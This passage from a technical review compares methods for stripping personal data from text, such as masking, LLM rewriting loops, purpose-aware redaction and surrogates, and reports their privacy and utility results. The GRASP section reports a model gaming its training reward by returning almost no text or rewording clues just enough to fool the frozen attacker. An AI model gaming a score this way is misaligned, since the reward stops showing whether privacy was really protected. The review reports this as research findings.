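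The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Jeon and colleagues had five models judge the same texts by GPT-4.1.

| Judge | Masking: security / utility | Two rounds of rewriting: security / utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 31.8% / 86.4% | 48.8% / 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.4% / 82.0% | 77.0% / 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.9% / 48.6% | 90.1% / 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.2% / 41.5% | 91.5% / 25.1% |
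| GPT-5 | 86.6% / 36.8% | 96.6% / 18.6% |

The larger models were stricter in judging what a text implies, so they counted more propositions of both kinds as removed. Jeon and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini partly because it made few errors in a check, rejecting 1.45% of true propositions and accepting 2.62% of those whose evidence was gone. They report no such check for the other judges. With all five judges, rewriting removed more private information than masking but also lost more useful content, though the size of either effect is uncertain.

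Rewriting can also add false statements. In GPT-4.1's rewritten texts, 3.36% of the propositions had no support in the original.

### Rewriting only the risky spans

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, describe AURA, a system designed to keep more of the text. First, a model with web search reads the original text and adds to the eight attributes any others that could identify this particular person. AURA then runs the loop from Staab and colleagues, but only to find the risky spans, which it identifies by comparing the loop's final version with the original. A model then writes several sets of replacements for those spans and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

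AURA chooses between the sets by discarding candidates that are still too specific, then picking the one that leaks least. It considers lost meaning only to break ties.

The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews in which an earlier attack had identified the interviewee. Three models with web search (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash) tried to identify the interviewees again from the edited versions. To measure how useful the edited text remained, the researchers paired facts about each interviewee's background with facts about what the person said, and checked how many of the 4,758 pairs a judge could recover.

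| Method | Interviewees identified, out of 53 | Pairs of facts recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Loop from Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA, eight attributes plus added ones | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

The ranges cover the three attackers and, for AURA, three rewriting models. The detailed instructions protected people less than the short ones, perhaps because they also specified what the model should preserve.

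AURA's gain in privacy came mainly from the added attributes. When AURA and the original loop both used the same eight attributes and GPT-4.1 as the rewriting model, attackers identified about 11 people on average after either one. AURA kept 6.4 percentage points more of the pairs, but with only 53 interviews, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 12.7 points.

Two of the rewriting models were open Qwen models that an organisation could run itself, but in the tests a hosted service ran them. A separate model with web search chose the added attributes from the unredacted interviews. An organisation following the same procedure would reveal its unredacted text to that model's provider, and perhaps some details to a search engine.

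The researchers also tested differentially private rewriting, which adds calibrated random noise to the choice of words to provide a mathematical privacy guarantee. The strictest setting prevented every identification but preserved none of the pairs. The loosest preserved 59.3% of them, less than any version of AURA.

### A stopping rule for small local models

Running the loop locally keeps the text private, but small models often make poor guesses. The rewriting model acts on every guess, so the text gets vaguer with each round even when nothing is left to hide. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, call these invented or trivial guesses "ghost leaks". They describe each round as a purchase:

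price of a round = utility lost / privacy gained

When the text doesn't support the guesses, rewriting it gains almost no privacy but still loses meaning, so the ratio of meaning lost to privacy gained rises sharply. The program never calculates this ratio because small models are unreliable at estimating such numbers. Instead, a third role, the arbitrator, checks each guess against the text and rates its validity as high, medium, low or invalid. The program ignores the guesses it considers unsupported and stops when no others remain. The same small model can play all three roles without extra training.

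The table shows the results with and without the arbitrator. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, served as attacker and judge.

| Texts and rewriting model | Guessed correctly, without / with | Utility, without / with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 525 synthetic conversations, Llama 3 8B | 19.5% / 21.3% | 0.730 / 0.879 |
| 525 synthetic conversations, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.6% / 20.9% | 0.826 / 0.924 |
| 885 Reddit posts about health, Llama 3 8B | 15.9% / 11.4% | 0.819 / 0.857 |

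The attacker guessed 44.4% of the attributes in the original conversations. Over the whole run, Llama without the arbitrator lost 0.27 of utility for a privacy gain of 0.25, or about 1.1 units of utility per unit of privacy. With the arbitrator, it lost about 0.5 units of utility per unit of privacy. DeepSeek also improved with the arbitrator, so over-editing is not limited to small models.

Three annotators checked 200 guesses and found that the arbitrator forwarded 95% of the genuine leaks with Llama but only 86% with Qwen 2.5 7B. About 40% of the guesses it forwarded were not genuine leaks.

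### Training a small model to rewrite

Small models can also be trained to rewrite text well. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) introduced SEAL, a small model that learned from examples of a larger model running the loop. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) starts from the same examples, which GPT-4o generated, and then adds reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and learns from a score.

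Their model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes eight versions of each training text. A frozen copy of the model guesses the writer's attributes from each version and rates how well it keeps the original meaning. Training then makes versions that score above their group's average more likely. The score is:

- privacy = 0.7 × (1 − share of attributes guessed) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence of the guesses)
- reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility

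Suppose the frozen copy guesses two of eight attributes from one version, with an average confidence of 0.8, and rates its utility at 0.8. The privacy score is 0.585 and the reward is 0.607. If it guesses one attribute from a second version, with a confidence of 0.6, and rates the utility at 0.6, the reward is 0.719. This reward is higher, even though the second version loses more meaning.

The researchers needed several rules to stop the model from exploiting the score. Without a length limit, it learned to return almost no text, which leaks no personal data. A rewrite therefore scores −1 if it is shorter than half the original, longer than twice the original, or has a utility below 0.55.

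When the reward penalised only correct guesses, the model also learned to keep a clue and reword it just enough to mislead the frozen copy. A stronger attacker, GLM-5, still correctly guessed 43.0% of the attributes in the harder test texts, compared with 37.7% under the final design, which penalises any confident guess.

The table shows utility and the share of attributes that GLM-5 guessed correctly for invented Reddit-style comments. The harder set contains more indirect clues.

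| Method | Main set: guessed / utility | Harder set: guessed / utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | 62.0% / 1.000 | 78.1% / 1.000 |
| Azure masking | 61.0% / 0.951 | 73.4% / 0.916 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% / 0.880 | 45.4% / 0.879 |
| SEAL, best balance | 26.2% / 0.791 | 42.0% / 0.804 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% / 0.815 | 37.9% / 0.780 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% / 0.683 | 33.2% / 0.706 |

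GRASP outperforms SEAL slightly on the main set and more clearly on the harder one. The utility scores overstate how well every method preserves meaning, because they average meaning with readability and the absence of invented content. GRASP's most private texts scored 0.982 for readability on the main set but only 0.421 for meaning. The model is also limited to the eight attributes in its training data, so a company that wanted to hide health conditions would have to retrain it.

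### How far the guessing model decides the result

All of these privacy scores measure what one model could guess on one occasion. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave the same texts to several attackers. Their method, TRACE, adds to the loop the words that a small model weighted most heavily when guessing and a step-by-step account of the guess. The table gives the share of attributes guessed correctly, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting for both methods.

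| Attacker | Original text | Loop from Staab and colleagues | TRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.9% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.1% | 36.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% |

Llama 2 could guess 28% of the attributes from the loop's output, while Gemini could guess 44% from the same text. An organisation that tested only with Llama 2 would therefore underestimate how much was still exposed. These percentages include lucky guesses. In another test, TRACE reduced correct guesses about gender from 79% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from chance.

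Attackers' success rates differ even more when they can search the web. After Presidio masked the text, GPT-4.1 Mini identified 26.6% of Wen and Li's 143 interviewees, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, identified 85.3%. Blocking web search would not remove the risk, because Kimi K3 and two other open-weight models each named between 15% and 28% of all 822 interviewees from memory.

A rewritten text that resists today's models may not resist later ones, and nobody can recall a text once it is public. In *Anonymity at Risk?* (June 2024), Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus found that the risk of language models re-identifying people in court decisions was minimal in the vast majority of cases "for now". The later results on interviews do not refute that finding, because court decisions are different texts, but the caution in "for now" was sensible. Li and colleagues recommend testing a dataset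 against several attackers before release and telling participants about the remaining risk. None of the studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

Restricting access is another protection. Ford and colleagues judge the risk of re-identification to be very low when de-identified medical notes stay inside secure research environments.

None of the attackers in these tests knew the people in the texts personally. A model with web search would probably not identify Ines, because depots do not usually publish night rotas, but a colleague could recognise her from her last sentence alone. Before the company shares rewritten messages within the depot, someone who works there should read a sample and try to name the writers.

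## How redaction affects the task that follows

Masking and rewriting both remove some meaning along with the personal data. RedacBench's utility score gives every harmless fact equal weight, but a task normally needs only a few of them. The simplest harm is losing a fact the task needs. If a tool removes "17 April" from Ines Halvorsen's message, nobody can put the date of the brake failure on the work order, because the message doesn't give it anywhere else.

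Redaction can also make it hard to tell people apart. In Ines's message, the word "colleague" still distinguishes the two employees even if both names become [PERSON]. But "[PERSON] told [PERSON] that [PERSON] had left the truck outside" could describe two people or three, and the reader can't tell who left it there.

A model trained on ordinary text may copy tags into its reply or treat them as unknown words. Surrogates avoid this but can introduce false facts, such as "Denver" in place of "Memphis".

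Researchers seldom measure these losses. Aghakasiri and colleagues reviewed studies that used language models to de-identify clinical notes and found only one that had measured how much clinical information remained.

### Customer-service chats

Albanese and colleagues measured privacy and usefulness on the same texts, a public collection of more than 10,000 conversations between customers and support agents. The collection has labels for eight types of fictional personal data: names, usernames, email addresses, phone numbers, account numbers, order numbers, street addresses and ZIP codes.

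The researchers compared their method, in which a local language model writes surrogates, with Google's Data Loss Prevention service (DLP), Presidio, and a method that two of the researchers published in 2023. The 2023 method uses BERT, a small language model, to estimate how likely each word is in its sentence. It deletes the unlikely words, which include most names and numbers, or replaces them with similar words.

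The usefulness test had GPT-3.5 answer questions about 50 of the conversations, such as what the customer's email address was or whether the customer seemed dissatisfied. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one from the original text. The "entity questions" column covers only questions that need a name or similar detail and that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly from the original.

For the last column, the researchers trained a small model to predict the original conversation's sentiment score (−1 to 1) from the redacted version. The column gives the model's average error, so lower is better. Lower is also better for topic distance, where 0 means no change.

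| Method | Recall | All questions | Entity questions | Same sentiment label | Topic distance | Training error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| Google DLP | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 1.000 | 0.0003 | 0.032 |
| Unlikely words deleted | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.997 | 0.022 | 0.417 |
| Unlikely words replaced | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.993 | 0.023 | 0.055 |
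| Surrogates from GPT-oss 20B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| Surrogates from DeepSeek-r1 7B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.038 |

Language-model surrogates perform far better on recall and question answering combined. A default Presidio installation does not look for five of the eight types of personal data, which probably explains much of its recall of 0.56.

A tool can score higher on the entity questions by leaving more personal data in the text. Google's tool left 35% of it, and GPT-3.5 answered 36% of the questions. Presidio left 44%, and GPT-3.5 answered 52%. These results are roughly what one would expect if GPT-3.5 could answer mainly when the tool had missed the value. A tool that replaced all the personal data with plain placeholders would score close to zero.

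Surrogates avoid this penalty because the researchers translated them back before scoring. If the tool had replaced "John Doe" with "David Smith", the answer "David Smith" counted as correct. Numbered placeholders could be translated back the same way, but the researchers didn't test them. The experiment therefore compares reversible with irreversible replacement as much as it compares surrogates with placeholders. The comparison is fair for a company that keeps the list of replacements and restores the names in each answer, but it is much less informative for a dataset released to people who will never have the list.

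The test was also small, with only fifty conversations. If each supplied one independent question, the margin of error on Presidio's score of 0.52 would be about 14 percentage points. The gap between 0.52 and 0.96 is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the two language models could be one or two answers.

The instruction covers every number and nobody measured precision, so "two shirts" could become "five shirts" without lowering any score unless a question was about the order.

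The sentiment results barely distinguish the methods. VADER, the scoring program, uses rules and a list of emotionally charged words, so removing names and phone numbers has little effect on its labels. Every method kept at least 99.3% of the labels, including the one that deleted so much that GPT-3.5 could answer only 26% of the entity questions. Topic distances are also small for all the methods.

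The training error has a similar weakness, because the small model was learning to predict VADER's score. The table has no row for a model trained on unredacted text, so readers can't tell how much redaction reduced accuracy. The errors for GPT-oss and Presidio are nearly equal. The error after deletion is much larger, at 0.417, possibly because the broken sentences disrupted the training. The emotional words were probably still there, since deletion kept 99.7% of the sentiment labels.

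### Housing in hospital notes

Testing on a real task gives a better idea of which facts matter. In *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could find pregnant patients with unstable housing at Providence, a health care provider in seven US states. Staff often mention unstable housing in notes but seldom enter it as a code. GPT-4 read 539 notes in their original form and in two de-identified versions. The table gives its results for current housing instability.

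| Version of the notes | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.906 | 0.831 |
| De-identified, real dates kept | 0.834 | 0.849 |
| De-identified, dates shifted or masked | 0.812 | 0.862 |

The reviewers found current instability in 223 of the notes. GPT-4 caught about 202 of these in the original notes, 186 when de-identification left the real dates in, and 181 after full de-identification. Changing the dates therefore accounts for only about five of the 21 extra misses.

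Replacing place names did more damage. In several notes, the de-identification software had replaced the patient's city or county with a medical facility, and in one case with a jail. GPT-4 then sometimes labelled the patient as unstably housed, or missed that the note was about housing. Shifted dates led it to treat past housing problems as current.

Ralevski and colleagues attribute the small rise in precision to GPT-4's answers varying between runs. Precision may also have risen because GPT-4 flagged fewer notes after full de-identification, about 210 compared with 243 before.

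The true drop in recall may be smaller than nine points. The researchers chose notes that GPT-4 or one of three other methods had flagged in their original form, and they used GPT-4's results to find cases that the reviewers had missed. Both steps favour GPT-4 on the original text. A newer model might make better use of the remaining context, but no model can work out that a jail in the redacted text was a city in the original.

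### Tasks that survive and tasks that do not

In newer clinical tests, too, the damage from redaction depended on which facts the task needed. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, asked three small open models to decide from 250 Spanish case reports whether each patient had a diagnosis in each of eight broad disease groups. The researchers replaced personal data with asterisks, random surrogates from the Faker library, or surrogates from a commercial product. None of the three methods changed accuracy by more than one percentage point.

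The results differed when the task was to identify the patient's age group from the same reports. Accuracy changed by at most 2.4 points with the commercial product, 5 to 7 points with asterisks, and 14 to 23 points with Faker, which draws ages at random. Age is a personal identifier, while the symptoms and test results that point to a diagnosis rarely are. Replacing an age with a random one is worse than removing it, because a model can sometimes infer a missing age from the rest of the report, but a false age looks real.

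The researchers work for Custodian Labs, which makes the commercial product. The product replaced only 52% of the labelled personal data in these reports, and the asterisks and Faker values replaced the same text. A tool that removed all of this data might have affected the diagnoses more.

Over-redaction can harm even a task that needs no personal data. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, ran 15 detectors on 400 German cardiology letters and then had a model extract the medications. Its F1 was 0.371 on the original letters and 0.364 when only text marked by at least eight detectors was replaced, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing everything that any detector marked lowered F1 to 0.346, a small but statistically significant loss. The model did poorly even on the original letters, so redaction might lower a better model's score more.

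Redacted text can usually still be classified by topic, sentiment or broad diagnosis, because these depend on ordinary words spread through the text. Tasks that depend on a particular date, age or place fail if the tool removes or falsifies that value. Questions about relations between people, or about one person across several documents, can be answered only if the tool uses the same replacement for a person wherever they appear.

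*TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes an open de-identification system for clinical notes, points out that replacing a name with a new random surrogate at each mention breaks the links between a patient's notes. One solution is to calculate the surrogate from the name with a secret key, so that the same name always gets the same surrogate.

Maier and colleagues tried to give each person a consistent surrogate but still lost many links. Their program ignores titles and capitals, so "Dr. Weber" and "weber" get the same surrogate, but "Weber" and "Kay Weber" do not. In a collection of Enron emails, people's surrogates changed between documents at a rate of 37.7%. The program also makes the opposite error, giving two unrelated people called Weber the same surrogate. A looser matching rule would reduce the first error but increase the second.

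### Placeholders or surrogates

Many comparisons of replacement styles also change the detector, which makes the results hard to interpret. One example is *SurrogateShield*, which describes a program that runs on the user's computer, replaces personal data in queries to an AI service, and restores the real values in the reply. Its creator compared the altered queries with the originals using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are.

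| Version of the query | BERTScore F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 100% |
| SurrogateShield's surrogates | 94.85% |
| Presidio's placeholders | 81.59% |

The average difference of 13.26 points over 1,123 invented queries is too large to be due to chance. But each tool detected personal data on its own, and Presidio replaced some dates that SurrogateShield left unchanged.

BERTScore also compares the queries, not the answers. "Denver" is similar to "Memphis", so the altered maintenance message would score well even though the work order would be wrong. The paper lists a study of answer quality as future work.

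Maier and colleagues put surrogates and plain tags into exactly the same places, so differences in detection could not affect the comparison. In one task, a model classified passages by the section of the letter they came from. Its score was 0.749 on the originals and fell by 0.072 with surrogates, but by only 0.038 with tags. Another task measured whether a name-finding model gave the same labels before and after replacement. Agreement was 0.611 with surrogates and 0.004 with tags, mostly because the model never labels "[PERSON]" as a name. Surrogates are the better choice if the text will go through software that relies on names, but tags may do less harm if the task is to classify whole passages.

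*CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder task, with 3,427 questions that each need information from both a table and the free text beside it. For example, a question might use a column to select records from a given year, then ask how many of them involved a certain event. The records are 322 Indian police reports that the researchers masked with Presidio, 400 complaints to a US financial regulator, and 500 hospital discharge notes.

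Llama 3.3 70B received the redacted records and then versions with plausible values in the gaps. The tests used seven ways of prompting the model or combining it with database queries. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Records | Average change when values replace the gaps |
| --- | --- |
| Police reports | +7.6 |
| Hospital notes | +3.7 |
| Financial complaints | −5.5 |

Filling the gaps helped in 12 of the 21 combinations of method and source and hurt in eight. Much of the gain on the police reports came from a plain prompt, whose score rose from 9.8 to 33.0. The other three prompting methods already scored above 31 and changed by less than two points. On the complaints, a prompt with worked examples lost 16.2 points. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the invented names distracted the model.

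The gain on the police reports may not come from surrogates, because the researchers had the original text and the filled-in version may contain some of the real values. All the scores were also low, and no combination of model and method reached 50 on the redacted records. The comparison used one model, and stronger models may be less sensitive to tags. Still, the study makes it unlikely that one replacement style is best for every task.

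Text used to train a model also needs variety. When Sadani and Kumar trained a name-finding model on text with surrogates, Faker's random names made better training data than those from their small language model, which kept reusing a few names.

Surrogates may also protect people better, though the evidence is mixed. *SurrogateShield* reports an attack in which Claude Haiku tried to recover 196 real values. It recovered three from the text with placeholders and none from the text with surrogates, a difference too small to rule out chance.

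Maier and colleagues gave a language model a passage from a European court judgment and ten names to choose from. It picked the right person 99.5% of the time from the original text, 34% with tags and 11% with surrogates, compared with 10% by guessing. The judgments are public, so the model had probably seen them in training, and the false names seem to have misled it. An attacker who knows how the tool works can remove the surrogates' added protection by changing each one back to "[PERSON]", which gives exactly the same text as the tagged version.

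### Surrogates in educational data

Researchers who study teaching often need transcripts that read naturally, so surrogates appeal to them. In *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, Ji, Shen and colleagues argue for surrogates partly because they hide the names that a tool misses. They cite an experiment in which expert readers searched medical texts for real identifiers among the surrogates. The readers found only 26.8% of the leaked identifiers, and 62.8% of the items they flagged were not leaks.

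The same property makes false alarms more harmful. If a tool mistakes "Newton" for a student's name, it might change "the Newton method" to "the David method", and nothing in the text would show the error.

Ji and colleagues also cite a 2025 test by Zambrano and colleagues in which GPT-4o found over 90% of the personal data but had a precision of only 0.579. At that precision, about 42 of every 100 surrogates would replace harmless text. Ji and colleagues measured only detection, so their study does not show how much surrogates help or harm research on teaching.

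Zhou and colleagues repaired a platform's redacted mathematics tutoring sessions, reducing the number of items labelled as personal data from 5,263 to 1,995. Before the repair, anyone using the sessions to study how students solve problems would have found hundreds of sums with a "licence number" label in the middle.

The repaired text is still partly invented, because a language model filled in the missing numbers as well as the missing names. A sum in it may not be the one the student wrote, which could make a count of students' mistakes wrong.

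### Removing only what the task does not need

Most tools decide what to remove by the type of data, regardless of what the text is for. Purpose-aware redaction removes only the personal data that the task does not need. *PII-Bench* (2025), which is unrelated to *PIIBench*, defines this for questions sent to an AI service. The tool must find the smallest set of personal details needed to answer the question and mask the rest.

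*CAPID* gives the example of a warehouse supervisor who has chronic back pain from lifting boxes, lives in Springfield, has two children and asks how to feel less tired after long shifts. Ordinary redaction would mask all four details. Purpose-aware redaction keeps the job and the back pain, which are relevant to the answer, and masks the town and the children.

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 wrote the training texts and questions, and five annotators corrected the labels. The resulting 2,307 examples show how often answering a question requires each type of detail.

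| Type of detail | Share that the question needs |
| --- | --- |
| Health | 56% |
| Occupation | 52% |
| Location | 48% |
| Date or time | 29% |
| Age | 26% |
| Family and relationships | 19% |
| Name | 1% |
| Code, such as an account number | 0% |

The last two rows are low partly because the researchers built each question around a pair of detail types and left names and codes out of the pairs. Still, a model doesn't need the supervisor's name to give advice on tiredness.

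Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on 150 Reddit posts. GPT-4 answered each question twice, once with all detected personal details masked and once with only those not needed for the answer masked. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred the answer with fewer details masked in 80% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred it in 79%.

That result is unsurprising, since more information usually leads to better answers. The test did not measure how easily somebody could identify the writers from the details the tool kept, which can be the most revealing part of a post. Of the unneeded details the model found in the Reddit posts, it recognised only 68% as unneeded, so nearly a third would have stayed in the text for no benefit. The researchers expect more difficulty in fields such as immigration law, where only an expert can tell which details matter.

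Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, apply a similar idea to social media posts, where the purpose is the writer's. A language model first identifies what the writer is trying to do, such as share information or express a feeling. It then lists the clues that reveal each private attribute and sets a limit for that attribute on a five-step scale, from almost no change to complete removal. It then rewrites the clues that are not needed for the writer's purpose.

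The table compares the method with Azure masking and with the adversarial rewriting loop from Staab and colleagues. It gives the share of attributes that an attacking model guessed correctly, then a utility score.

| Method | Reddit-style posts: guessed / utility | Synthetic comments: guessed / utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | 65.0% / 1.000 | 60.7% / 1.000 |
| Azure masking | 41.1% / 0.833 | 49.9% / 0.807 |
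| Adversarial rewriting | 36.5% / 0.789 | 33.4% / 0.721 |
| Shen and colleagues | 35.3% / 0.923 | 41.0% / 0.923 |

On the first set, their method protects privacy about as well as adversarial rewriting and keeps much more of the text. On the second, the attacker guessed noticeably more from their version, so some of the extra utility came from weaker privacy protection. The utility score is also partly based on word overlap with the original, which favours any method that changes little, and it does not test whether the text is still usable for a task.

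The right redactions for Ines's message depend on what the company wants to do with it. Besides the work order, the company might want a monthly count of faults by machine, or advice for its occupational health officer on whether someone with epilepsy should train staff at night.

| Part of the message | Work order | Monthly fault count | Health advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines Halvorsen | tag, restore later | remove | tag, restore later |
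| Memphis depot | keep | remove | remove |
| pallet jack | keep | keep | keep |
| 17 April | keep | keep only "April" | remove |
| (901) 555-4821 | tag, restore later | remove | tag, restore later |
| Jack (the colleague) | remove | remove | remove |
| the only night trainer with epilepsy | remove | remove | keep, but without "the only" |

None of the three tasks requires Jack's name or the words "the only". The other details are necessary for one task but an avoidable risk in another, so no single list of types to redact would suit all three. Sending several redacted versions to one provider weakens the protection, because the provider could match them by the details they share.

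### Putting the real values back

A company that keeps a list of its replacements can reverse them in the model's answer. *SurrogateShield* does this on the user's computer. It stores an encrypted list for each conversation and keeps two copies of the conversation, one with the real values for the user and one with the replacements for the AI service. Without the second copy, real names that the program had restored in earlier answers would go to the service with the next question.

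The program restores the values in three steps:

1. It searches the reply for each complete surrogate, starting with the longest, and puts back the real value.
2. If it cannot find a surrogate, it looks for the separate words, in case the model wrote "Ashley" for "Ashley Wise".
3. If that fails as well, it accepts a close but inexact match.

The second step applies only to surrogates that the first did not find. Otherwise, a program that had already replaced the surrogate "Ashley Wise" with the real name might also change "Ashley County" in the same reply. *SurrogateShield* reports that no surrogate remained in the replies to its 1,124 test queries, but warns that a model could paraphrase a name so much that the program cannot recognize it.

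Restoring the original values afterward works when the model only has to copy them. For example, the model can draft a letter from "Ashley Wise" as well as from the real sender. Restoring them doesn't work when the answer depends on the value. One test query is about the Medicare options of a 34-year-old woman in a particular ZIP code. If the program sends a different ZIP code, the model may describe health plans from another area, and restoring the original code won't correct the plans. The same problem occurs when the model has to sort names alphabetically, add up amounts or count the days to a deadline.

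For some questions, the program changes the value only slightly. If someone asks for restaurants or pharmacies near an address, it moves the house number by between two and eight and keeps the street, so the service still receives the user's approximate location. If the query mentions certain sensitive subjects, such as HIV, domestic violence or immigration, the program replaces the whole address, even though this makes the answer less useful.

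The work order needs none of this. The model can use the real place, date and machine, and it only has to copy the contact details. With numbered placeholders, its answer might be:

> Repair the brake on a pallet jack at the Memphis depot. The brake failed on 17 April. Contact: [PERSON_1], [PHONE_1].

The company's system then fills in Ines's name and number before the crew sees the order. Surrogates would work here too, but if the system failed to replace a surrogate phone number, the crew would call a stranger, whereas a leftover "[PHONE_1]" would lead them to ask the office for the number.

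## Combined pipelines, speed and the choice of threshold

Patterns, trained models and language models miss different personal data, so many organisations run more than one of them on the same text. Usually, patterns and checksums find identifiers with a fixed form, such as card numbers, and a small trained model finds names. A language model or a person then decides the cases that depend on context.

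### Dividing the work

Zafar and Nowaczyk's test supports this division. The table shows recall on their 560 messy texts for Presidio, which finds names with spaCy, and for the small language model Qwen2.5-3B.

| Type of data | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social Security number | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| IP address | 1.000 | 0.863 |
| Name | 0.951 | 0.777 |
| Phone number | 0.763 | 1.000 |

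The researchers propose running spaCy, patterns and a language model in parallel and merging the findings, so that the pipeline misses only what every part misses. If the two tools' misses on names were unrelated, the merged pipeline would miss about 1% of names (0.049 × 0.223). They did not build the pipeline. Its actual miss rate would probably be higher, because both tools are likely to struggle with unusual names.

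Merging tools also combines their false alarms. Presidio's date recogniser marked numbers such as "6574" and "79327" as dates, and a merged pipeline would remove those numbers unless a later step rejected them. Rajgarhia and colleagues measured how much such steps help. Their patterns and GPT-4o together had an F1 of 0.511. Asking GPT-4o to choose one type wherever several patterns had matched raised it to 0.585. The last step raised it to 0.657 by dropping lower-priority findings that lay inside longer ones and having GPT-4o check short numbers, such as ages, against the neighbouring sentences.

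Their pipeline sends every text to GPT-4o. A cheaper arrangement is a cascade, in which a text goes on to the next tool only if the current one is unsure. *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (2026) calculates the cost of a document as the sum of the steps it passes through. The same sum works for time:

average time = time of the small tool + share passed on × time of the language model

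If the small tool takes 13 milliseconds (ms), the language model takes 5 seconds and the small tool sends it 10% of texts, the average is about half a second per text. But nothing rechecks a text that the small tool wrongly passes as clean. In Ines Halvorsen's message, the small tool might confidently mark her name and phone number, so the language model would never receive the sentence about the night trainer.

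Human reviewers will also miss whatever a tool misses if they check only the text it flagged. In *The Tragedy of Convenience*, a language model picked out the candidates and people then validated them, so the method could not find anything the model had missed. To detect such misses, someone also has to read a sample of the unflagged text.

Detection tools sometimes cover too few types of personal data to be useful. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 documents, tested four detectors. Presidio found 97% of the documents with a Social Security number, and Microsoft's Azure service found 70%. But all four missed seven of the eleven sensitive types that the auditors recorded, and none distinguished a home address from an employer's. The auditors annotated documents by hand instead.

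### The test on 100 CVs

In November 2026, Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs a company could use to remove personal data from text before sending it to a language model. They tested these on 100 program-generated CVs for warehouse jobs, averaging 523 characters. Each CV contained nine values to remove, including a referee's name and phone number, and six terms to keep, such as the employer and "pallet jack".

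All four designs search for the CV owner's full name, which the service already has, and for each part of it, ignoring capitalization. The program also uses patterns for street addresses, ZIP codes and dates of birth, then merges overlapping findings and gives each distinct value a numbered placeholder.

The designs differ in how they find everything else:

- **Regex** uses only patterns and the known-person rule.
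- **Presidio** looks for six types of data with a large spaCy model and a threshold of 0.4.
- **Hybrid** uses Presidio for names and patterns for the rest.
- **Fast hybrid** runs only spaCy's name-finding component, without Presidio, and uses patterns for the rest.

The three designs that used a model also cut any name that ran over a line break and ignored names that contained a word on a stop-list.

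| Design | Start-up time | Median time per CV | Slowest 5% take at least | Personal data caught | Terms kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regex | 0.8 ms | 0.20 ms | 0.49 ms | 88.9% | 100% |
| Presidio | 5,021 ms | 37.59 ms | 49.96 ms | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid | 1,417 ms | 30.23 ms | 43.42 ms | 100% | 100% |
| Fast hybrid | 1,699 ms | 13.48 ms | 17.10 ms | 100% | 100% |

Regex missed only the 100 referees' names. The researchers timed 300 redactions per design on one workstation without a graphics card, and compared the times with the median language-model call in another workload, which took 9,120 ms. Presidio would add 0.41% to that call and the fast hybrid 0.15%, a difference no user would notice. Speed matters more for large batches, where one processor core can redact about 74 CVs a second with the fast hybrid and 27 with Presidio. Start-up time matters for services that reload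 the program for each request. The other two designs with a model ran after Presidio and probably started faster because the computer had already loaded some of the files.

The perfect recall is much weaker evidence than it looks. In both hybrids, patterns and the known-person rule find eight of the nine values, as in the regex design. The trained model only had to find the referee, and the generator chose every referee from a list of five names. Finding five names out of five is compatible with a true recall as low as 55%. The referee's name also always appeared in the same place, before a job title and a phone number. The template helped the patterns too, because every date of birth followed a label they match. The stop-list was fitted to these same CVs. The researchers expect misses on real text.

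In *Hardening x402*, Stantchev (2026) tested Presidio on 2,000 synthetic records of the kind that AI agents send with online payments. Presidio found every email address and card number but only 55% of the names, because many appeared in web addresses as "john-smith" or in shortened forms. Pattern matching alone found none of the names.

The known-person rule should transfer best to other work. A maintenance desk that knows Ines is logged in can remove her name even if the model misses it. But if Jack had written the message, the rule would also remove the "jack" from "pallet jack".

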